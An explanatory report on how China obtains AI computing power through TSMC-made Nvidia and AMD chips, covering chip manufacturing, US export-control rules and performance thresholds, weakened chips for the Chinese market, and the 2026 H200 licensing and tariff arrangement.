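# How China's AI Computing Power Depends on the Foundries That Make Nvidia and AMD Chips

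## How an AI chip is made and which laws follow it

Chinese companies train and run most of their artificial intelligence (AI) on chips made outside China, chiefly by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The designers are usually American, mainly Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, and its smaller rival AMD. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the more powerful of these chips to China. Chinese users have continued to use foreign-made chips through legal sales of weaker chips, smuggling and rental. China also has its own foundries, the most advanced being Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), but they make fewer and weaker AI chips than TSMC.

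China's reliance on foreign chips predates the US restrictions. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Western companies designed these chips, but the silicon came largely from Taiwan, so developers who depend on Nvidia also depend on TSMC.

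### From a design in California to a data centre

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and the industry now usually measures AI computing power against it. Nvidia designed the chip at its headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and owns the design, but has no factory that could make it. When the design is finished, the engineers hand over files that specify the position of each of the chip's about 80 billion transistors.

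TSMC turns those files into masks, which work like stencils. Its machines shine light through each mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that is coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines etch away the exposed pattern, deposit new material and polish the surface. TSMC repeats these steps for each layer, which takes months. It then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon. The H100 contains one processor die. Nvidia (2022) gives its area as 814 square millimetres, which is very large for a chip and leaves room for only about 60 on a wafer. The full design has 144 processing blocks, but the fastest version of the H100 uses only 132, so Nvidia can still sell a die with a few faulty blocks.

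A processor die holds very little memory, and running an AI model takes a great deal. Chipmakers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. The fastest version of the H100 has five stacks with a total of 80 gigabytes. SK Hynix of South Korea supplied the memory for the first H100s. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung (also Korean) and the American firm Micron as the company's memory suppliers.

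Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory stacks into one working chip. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far finer wiring than a circuit board, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. TSMC (2025) lists plants for this kind of work at Chiayi and Tainan in Taiwan. Even a working die can't be used as an AI chip without this step, so a shortage of packaging capacity or HBM limits output just as a shortage of wafers does.

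The chip then leaves TSMC. Nvidia hires contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, to assemble and test its finished products. Nvidia's H100 white paper describes boards that carry four or eight of the chips, which Nvidia offers to other companies as building blocks for their own servers. Those companies add processors, networking, cooling and a case, and sell the servers to a cloud company, a reseller or the data centre's operator.

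Control over the chip therefore passes through several companies. Nvidia decides what to build and whom to supply. TSMC decides how much of its capacity Nvidia gets, and the memory makers do the same for HBM. Once a server maker has the boards, it sells them to its own customers, whom Nvidia may know only at second hand. TSMC is even further from the final user. It told investors in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses the chips (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a fair description of the business, though TSMC also has an interest in making the point, since it affects how much blame the company should carry for chips that reach users who should not have them.

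### Why so few foundries can do this work

A foundry draws circuits with light, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. The older generation of machines uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the newer generation uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make processors in large volumes. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

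With the older machines, SMIC relies on multiple patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times, slightly shifted each time, to draw finer lines than a single exposure could. TSMC also used deep-ultraviolet light for its first 7-nanometre process, which it used to make Nvidia's A100 of 2020. (Such figures are names for generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure anything on the chip.) But finer patterns need more exposures, and each one takes time and adds a risk of misalignment. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, put SMIC's limit at 7 nanometres and attributed it to US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

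A chip designer whose manufacturing process is a generation or two behind gets fewer transistors on each die. The designer cannot make up for this with a much bigger die, because a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once and the H100's die is already close to that. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, a trade-press comparison, lists the A100 at 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. That is about 66 million per square millimetre, against 98 million for the H100. The newer process let Nvidia fit about 50% more transistors into slightly less space. The other way to get more transistors is to join several dies in one package, which uses more wafers and packaging capacity for each chip.

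Yield is the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC at 7 nanometres and 90% for TSMC. At those rates, a wafer with room for 60 dies would produce fewer than 30 working dies at SMIC and 54 at TSMC. The figures date from mid-2025, and yield depends heavily on a chip's size and layout, so they are better evidence that the gap is wide than of its exact size. A foundry with poor yields can still make chips if someone pays for the waste, and the Chinese state has supported SMIC with large sums.

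The table lists the chips that matter most to China's supply.

| Chip | Designer | Foundry | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | TSMC | 7 nm (N7) |
| H100 | Nvidia | TSMC | 4 nm class (4N) |
| H20 | Nvidia | TSMC | 4 nm class (4N) |
| H200 | Nvidia | TSMC | 4 nm class (4N) |
| B200 | Nvidia | TSMC | 4 nm class (4NP) |
| MI308 | AMD | TSMC | 5 nm and 6 nm |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | TSMC, through an intermediary, and SMIC | 7 nm |
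| Ascend 910C | Huawei | TSMC, through an intermediary, and SMIC | 7 nm |

Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 share one design, called Hopper. The H100 and H200 differ mainly in their memory, while the H20 has had most of its processing power removed for the Chinese market. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, is Nvidia's main rival in China. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many of the dies in the two Huawei chips each foundry made. McGuire raises the possibility that most or even all of them came from TSMC.

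### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 can go from a TSMC plant in Taiwan to an assembly line elsewhere in Asia and then to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States, but US export law still applies to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, applies the law to such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which is a family of rules with a common structure. A foreign-made item falls under US export law if it meets one condition about how it was made and another about where, or to whom, it is going.

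An item meets the manufacturing condition if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component, and production includes all stages from engineering through assembly to final inspection. A chip therefore meets the condition if even one essential machine on its production line was built with the specified American technology. TSMC's plants use many such machines, including ones from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

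Any serious competitor to TSMC would be in the same position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that production of the most advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. A regulator has reason to overstate its reach, but TSMC's conduct supports the claim. When the first Trump administration extended the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, although neither company is American. TSMC could hardly have kept its most advanced plants running without American machines, parts and servicing.

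BIS has widened the rule's destination condition over time. In October 2022 it applied the rule to powerful AI chips bound for China. A year later it added many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, to make it harder to route chips to China through third countries. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are going. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore needs a licence to receive an H100 in Singapore, while a Japanese company generally doesn't need one to receive the same chip for a data centre in Japan.

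High-bandwidth memory (HBM) came under the same system in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on it as a product in its own right. The agency explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that advanced AI models need the capacity and speed that HBM provides. The rules treat HBM differently depending on whether it is shipped alone or inside a chip. McGuire points out that the H200 contains a type of HBM that a supplier may not ship to China separately.

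A BIS licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies with details of the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can grant the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country. Its effect depends on how BIS decides applications, so the government can stop sales or allow some of them without changing the rule. BIS gives military reasons for the controls, above all that AI could improve China's weapons and military decision-making, and also cites mass surveillance and other human rights violations.

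Enforcing these laws depends on someone in the supply chain knowing what the chip is and where it will end up. A buyer's false declaration does not change which law applies to a shipment, but it may well get the shipment through. Customers can also misdescribe the chips they order from foundries. In January 2025, BIS adopted a due diligence rule that requires foundries to presume an advanced chip is controlled unless specified checks show otherwise.

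### Measuring a chip's power

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each value that the chip processes. AI can use short, imprecise numbers, and most chips process shorter numbers faster. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length is meant to prevent designers from gaining an advantage by quoting the speed at one precision instead of another. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's.

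Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that rate depends on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The A100 scores 4,992, just above it, which fits the original aim of stopping chips as good as the A100 or better. Chips below the threshold can still need a licence if BIS's second measure, performance density, is high. This is TPP divided by die area. Without it, a company could buy many small chips that each stayed under the limit and wire them together.

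TPP is a legal measure and is awkward for adding up a country's supply of computing power. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, which lets them combine very different chips into one total. One unit equals the computing power of one H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. An H20 counts as 296 ÷ 1,979, or 0.15, so a million H20s come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. A B200, from the generation after Hopper, counts as about 2.3.

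Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out memory, which matters more than arithmetic for some work. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every word or fragment of a word. The H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second between memory and processor, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model at most 48 times a second. The H200 moves 4.8 trillion bytes and could read it 69 times, yet both chips count as one H100-equivalent. The H20 counts as only 0.15, but it moves 4 trillion bytes and could read the model 57 times, more than the H100. The H20's weaker arithmetic matters more when a chip serves many users at once or trains a new model, because the chip then does much more arithmetic for each reading. BIS later took memory into account, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, as did any other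 chip that matched it in memory bandwidth or in the speed of its links to other chips.

Totals in H100-equivalents also leave out software, the other large omission. Nearly all AI developers write for CUDA, the programming system that Nvidia introduced in 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers often complain that it is unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Developers who cannot keep a chip busy get less than its peak performance. The Ascend 910C has about 76% of the H100's processing power on paper, but it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That is one developer's result, and it reflects memory as well as software, but DeepSeek had strong reasons to want a domestic chip to do well. The totals are therefore likely to overstate the performance of Huawei's chips somewhat, and to understate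 how useful H20s are to a company whose main business is answering users' questions.

### The five routes

Foreign-made chips come to serve Chinese users in five ways:

1. Nvidia and AMD sell weakened chips, such as the H20 and the MI308, that they designed to fit under the American limits.
2. Nvidia may ship the much stronger H200 to particular Chinese customers under licences, the first of which the US government granted in February 2026.
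3. Smugglers and dishonest resellers divert servers, declaring a buyer or country that needs no licence and sending the chips on to China.
4. Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over a network (remote access), so that the hardware never enters China.
5. TSMC made dies of Huawei's design for an intermediary that hid the real customer, and Huawei put them into its own Ascend chips.

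## Weakened chips made for the Chinese market: the A800, H800, H20 and MI308

In October 2022, BIS issued its first controls on AI chips. About a month later, Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, the first of several chips that Nvidia and AMD weakened just enough to sell in China without a licence. BIS tightened the limits a year later and again in 2025, and each time the designers had to reduce a different specification.

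### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The 2022 controls applied only to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 met both thresholds, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processor unchanged, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800.

BIS looked at links because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results as they work, and slow links leave the processors idle. But the rules did not limit how fast a processor could be if the chip's links were slow. The H800, which followed in 2023, had the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, which was more than three times the threshold. To make it, Nvidia cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and removed most of its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists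 need for simulations but AI developers hardly use.

Because of the slower links, developers lost some speed and had to do a good deal of extra engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and arranged the work so that most of the traffic moved while the other blocks were calculating. Even with 15% of the blocks set aside, V3 was one of the strongest open models of its time.

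### Less arithmetic: the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. A TPP of 4,800 or more was now enough to require a licence, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 also needed a licence if their performance density (TPP divided by die area) was 1.6 or higher. For those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density threshold was 3.2.

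Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the lower band. Its TPP is 2,368 and its die area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. Both the TPP and the density are a little under the limits.

That calculation assumes that the H20 uses the same full-size die as the H100. As far as outside analysts can tell, it does, with 78 processing blocks switched on instead of 132. The rule also makes a much smaller die unlikely, because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 stays below a density of 3.2 only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the same performance on a small, cheap die.

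To make the H20, Nvidia switched off all but 78 of the H100's 132 blocks, leaving 59% of them, and slowed the units that do AI arithmetic in the blocks that remained. Together, these changes cut the chip's AI arithmetic speed to just 15% of the H100's. Nvidia kept the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which the new rule no longer counted, and raised the memory from 80 to 96 gigabytes.

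An H20 therefore takes about as much of TSMC's output as an H100 does. It needs one die of the same size and the same kind of advanced packaging, and it carries six stacks of HBM where the H100 has five. A wafer has room for about 60 dies, so 1.5 million H20s would take at least 25,000 wafers. That is enough for roughly 1.5 million H100s, but the H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Totals in H100-equivalents greatly understate how much foundry capacity has gone to China. However, a die with 100 working blocks is too faulty for an H100 but good enough for an H20, so Nvidia could have made some H20s from dies it would otherwise have thrown away. Those H20s would not have taken dies from other customers, but nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

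### Why the H20 runs finished models well

With a single user, the H20's faster memory lets it generate an answer slightly sooner than the H100. With more users, speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because it reads each parameter from memory once and applies it to all of their answers. For a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, every new word or word fragment takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter.

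The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second, which limits it to about 2,100 words a second across all users. It can read this 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second, so it reaches that limit with 37 users. The H100 can produce about 14,100 words a second, but only with nearly 300 simultaneous users. The H20 produces more than the H100 with up to about 44 users. With more users, the H100 produces more, eventually reaching nearly seven times the H20's output.

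Memory capacity, however, favours the H20. The chip has to store both the model and each user's conversation, and in most designs it rereads the conversation for every new word. Once the model is loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for conversations and the H100 has 10. A single H100 may run out of memory long before it has enough users to keep its processor busy, although an operator can avoid this by spreading the model over several chips.

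The H20 performs worst when a user submits a long document. The chip can process the whole text at once, so its speed is limited by how fast it does arithmetic, and it takes six or seven times as long as the H100. Training is limited in the same way. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for running models. That is fair for long conversations and small groups of users, but it overstates the H20's performance overall.

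### How many Nvidia sold

ChinaTalk takes its sales figures from Epoch AI and is more confident in them than in its figures for smuggling or rental, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

| Chip | Main cut | Sold without a licence | Estimated units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
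| H800 | Links slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s | 2023, until October | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | About 85% of AI arithmetic | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Chinese customers bought almost 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided less than twice as much counted computing power in total. By that measure, the 2023 rule worked much better than the 2022 one.

Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s, were legally delivered to China in 2024. Most were probably H20s, because the H800 had needed a licence since autumn 2023. The estimates fit ChinaTalk's total, but a count by the market research firm IDC fits less well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025, even though the H20 could no longer be sold freely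 after April that year. IDC may have included workstation cards and other products that analysts of large-scale AI computing usually leave out.

### The ban of April 2025 and the reversal in July

BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The new requirement targeted the features that Nvidia had not weakened. According to press reports, it limited memory speed to 1,400 gigabytes a second, about a third of the H20's 4,000.

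The ban left Nvidia with large stocks of H20s and few other buyers, since customers who could buy an H100 had little use for a chip with so much less computing power. Nvidia first warned investors of a loss of up to $5.5 billion, but the final charge was about $4.5 billion because it reused some of the materials. The ban also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to turn to smugglers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. The deal raised legal problems because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for licences. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation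 to put the deal into effect.

By then the Chinese government had become the larger obstacle. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips after the interview. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 could be secretly controlled from afar, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. A 15% share of that for the US government would be about $7.5 million.

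### AMD's MI308

AMD similarly derived the MI308 from the MI300X, its competitor to the H100. The MI308 reportedly keeps all 192 gigabytes of memory but only about a quarter of the processing blocks. In April 2025, BIS stopped unlicensed sales of both the MI308 and the H20. AMD (2026) puts the resulting charge at $800 million, which covers inventory and related costs rather than lost sales, as SiliconANGLE (2025) described it.

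AMD waited longer than it had hoped for permission to resume sales. Taipei Times (2025) reported that AMD's licence applications were still under review in August, and AMD (2025) recorded no Chinese MI308 revenue for the third quarter. In the fourth quarter it shipped about $390 million worth, to fill orders that its chief executive, Lisa Su, said customers had placed "very early in 2025" (TrendForce, 2026). Because it had already written off the chips it sold, AMD (2026) reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, leaving a net cost of $440 million for the year.

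Estimates of the number of AMD chips in China differ widely. ChinaTalk gives 32,500 to date, while IDC counted 160,000 in 2025 alone. ChinaTalk's figure looks incomplete. Dividing $390 million by 32,500 gives exactly $12,000, which suggests that someone divided that one quarter's revenue by an assumed price per chip. If so, the estimate leaves out everything AMD shipped before April 2025.

The higher number is hard to reconcile with AMD's accounts. At $12,000 each, 160,000 chips would have brought in $1.9 billion. Su told analysts that the restrictions "effectively eliminated" Chinese sales in the second quarter, and there were none in the third, so about $1.5 billion would have had to come from the first few months of the year. IDC's figure, as reported, does not specify models and may include cheaper AMD cards. The true number of MI308s is probably between the two.

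ChinaTalk's conversion to H100-equivalents also looks wrong. It counts the 32,500 chips as 21,523, or 0.66 each. But any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.30 of an H100. A ratio of 0.66 implies about 1,310 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Blablová and Rahman list 1,307 trillion for the full MI300X at 16 bits, so ChinaTalk may have used the wrong chip's specification. At 0.30 each, the ceiling for sales without a licence, the 32,500 chips come to less than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and even 160,000 would come to less than 49,000.

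AMD's Chinese business shrank again in 2026. Sun (2026) reported that the company expected about $100 million of MI308 sales in the first quarter and that Su thought it "prudent" to forecast nothing beyond that. Sun also reported that AMD had applied for a licence to sell the stronger MI325. On the first-quarter earnings call, AMD (2026) confirmed that Chinese revenue had fallen from the previous quarter. Its August outlook no longer mentioned China separately. AMD can afford the loss. The Straits Times' *AMD sales forecast tops estimates on soaring AI chip demand* (2026) put its data-centre sales at $8.5 billion for the third quarter, so another $100 million from China would have added about 1%.

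### Workstation cards in 2026

Nvidia also had a weaker product that needed no licence, the RTX 6000D graphics card. According to cash.ch's *Nvidia nimmt Verkauf von Grafikprozessorchips nach Peking wieder auf*, Nvidia introduced the card for China in July 2025, when it announced the H20's return, and described it as fully compliant and suited to smart factories and logistics. Reuters gave its memory speed as 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the reported limit of 1,400. At that speed it could read a 70-gigabyte model 20 times a second, about a third of the H20's rate.

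Chinese companies showed little interest at first because they thought the card was expensive for what it did and hoped Washington would allow something better. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop buying it. A year later they were competing for its successor, the RTX PRO 5500, which has similar performance. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the newer cards at about $11,400 each, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. The buyers mainly want the cards to run finished models.

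Most of those orders will go unfilled. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested. *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* (Stockton) cites a November Bloomberg report that Nvidia would fill about 1% of the orders in the next few months and deliver 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. Customers who expect to receive only a fraction of their orders have an incentive to request more than they need, so the 6 million figure probably overstates real demand. Chinese policy could reduce deliveries further. Nvidia complains of China's own limits on American imports, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

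Cards that need no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, so 700,000 of them would add at most about 212,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than all the H20s combined. They use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and don't need TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but they do need TSMC's wafers. Stockton reports that the RTX PRO 5500 has as many processing cores as Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, whose die measures about 750 square millimetres. If the two share a die, filling orders for 6 million cards would take roughly 90,000 wafers, more than three times as many as the H20 took. Reuters' sources expect that from 2027 Nvidia will instead use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

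## The H200 licence of 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and was the most capable AI chip the US government had let Chinese customers buy since the first controls of 2022. Chinese companies soon ordered more than 2 million. Eleven months later, only a small fraction had reached mainland China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. Each sale needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, which were seldom willing to give it at the same time.

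Trump set the US government's share at 25%, up from 15% in the H20 deal of the previous August. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* adds that AMD and Intel would get the same terms. The offer excluded Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, and Trump did not say how many H200s Nvidia could sell.

### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell such chips in China under a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below a certain performance level. Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can still refuse one. In a BIS press release, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales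 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

To fit under the performance ceiling, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls well below both limits. AMD's MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 far exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States to China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when the same chips would go to China from any other country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports of certain advanced* (2026), a law firm's summary. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia cannot ship it directly from there to China under the new policy. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. ByteDance could apply for H200s for a data centre in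 Shanghai, but it was unlikely to get a licence for the same chips in Malaysia.

The exporter must also show that its sales to China stay within a cap:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States

The American total covers shipments from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the test for a single model can be applied by counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, could not use this policy because it would have no American sales.

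To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity that would otherwise produce chips of a similar or newer generation for users in the United States. This condition makes TSMC's production schedule part of an American licensing decision. The claim about capacity is hard to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made without the Chinese orders. BIS promises routine checks, but Nvidia knows far more than the agency does about its own orders and capacity.

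The rule bars military users, including those who would use the chips remotely. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of the expected remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Read strictly, this restriction would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from training a model on its H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as Alibaba has often done with its models. The rule does not specify how BIS would find out which chips were used to train a published model.

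Finally, every shipment must undergo testing in the United States by an independent laboratory that has its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale. The laboratory checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the licence application, and it can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. This guards against an exporter shipping chips more powerful than the licence allows, but it does not restrict who uses the chips after they arrive.

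### The 25% tariff and the route through the United States

Trump signed a proclamation on January 14 placing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) limits the tariff to chips in two narrow performance bands. The lower band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The upper band covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second. The table compares the bands and the BIS ceiling with the manufacturers' published specifications.

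| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the BIS ceiling | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The bands cover the two chips that BIS gave as examples in its rule but not their close relatives, so the drafters very probably had those two in mind. The proclamation also exempts chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and government use, among other purposes. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States. In practice, these are chips on their way to China.

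Taxing exports through an import duty is odd, but it offered a way around the legal objections to the earlier 15% deal. Since BIS would license only chips that passed through the United States, the government could collect its 25% when the chips arrived. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback.

A licensed H200 therefore takes a long way round:

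1. TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan, and a contract manufacturer mounts it on a board.
2. An importer brings the board into the United States and pays the duty.
3. The laboratory tests its sample, and the exporter sends the results to BIS.
4. The exporter ships the board to China, in many cases to Hong Kong.
5. The buyer brings it into mainland China, if the Chinese government permits.

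Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* lists manufacture by TSMC among the terms of the arrangement. The BIS rule does not name a foundry, but TSMC is the only one that makes the H200, so the effect is the same. The rule requires the testing to take place in the US customs territory, which excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can store and handle goods without paying duty.

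BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story, reports a price of about $27,000 a chip for Chinese customers. If customs officers valued an H200 at that price, the duty would be $6,750. The importer owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, before anyone knows whether China will admit the chip.

### Chinese orders against American ones

Nvidia had largely moved on from the H200 when Trump reopened the Chinese market. Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. About 100,000 of those were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with a general-purpose processor. An eight-chip H200 module was to cost about 1.5 million yuan, only a quarter more than an H20 module had cost and about 15% less than on the unofficial market.

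At $27,000 each, 2 million chips would have cost $54 billion. As with the workstation cards, the orders may overstate real demand. Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The cap would also have ruled out exports of 2 million H200s, because Nvidia would first have had to ship 4 million to American customers. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put sales of all Hopper chips outside China at about 4 million. That figure includes H100s, and it covers buyers in Europe and the rest of Asia as well as the United States.

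The Japan News' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock first. For later deliveries, Nvidia asked TSMC to start making more H200s in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia said that licensed sales to China would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers.

That is much less plausible for new chips than for chips already in a warehouse. Increasing the supply from 700,000 chips to 2 million would have required 1.3 million more processor dies, or about 22,000 wafers even if every die worked. It would also have required 7.8 million stacks of HBM3E, the memory used in the H200, because each chip has six.

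Nvidia could have used the same parts for Blackwell chips. A B200 contains two large dies made on a similar process and eight stacks of HBM3E. It counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and an H200 counts as one. With 1.3 million dies, Nvidia could make 650,000 B200s, equal to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With 7.8 million memory stacks, it could make 975,000 B200s, equal to about 2.2 million. If wafers are the scarce part, each new H200 for China leaves other customers with about 1.15 fewer H100-equivalents. If memory is scarce, they get about 1.7 fewer.

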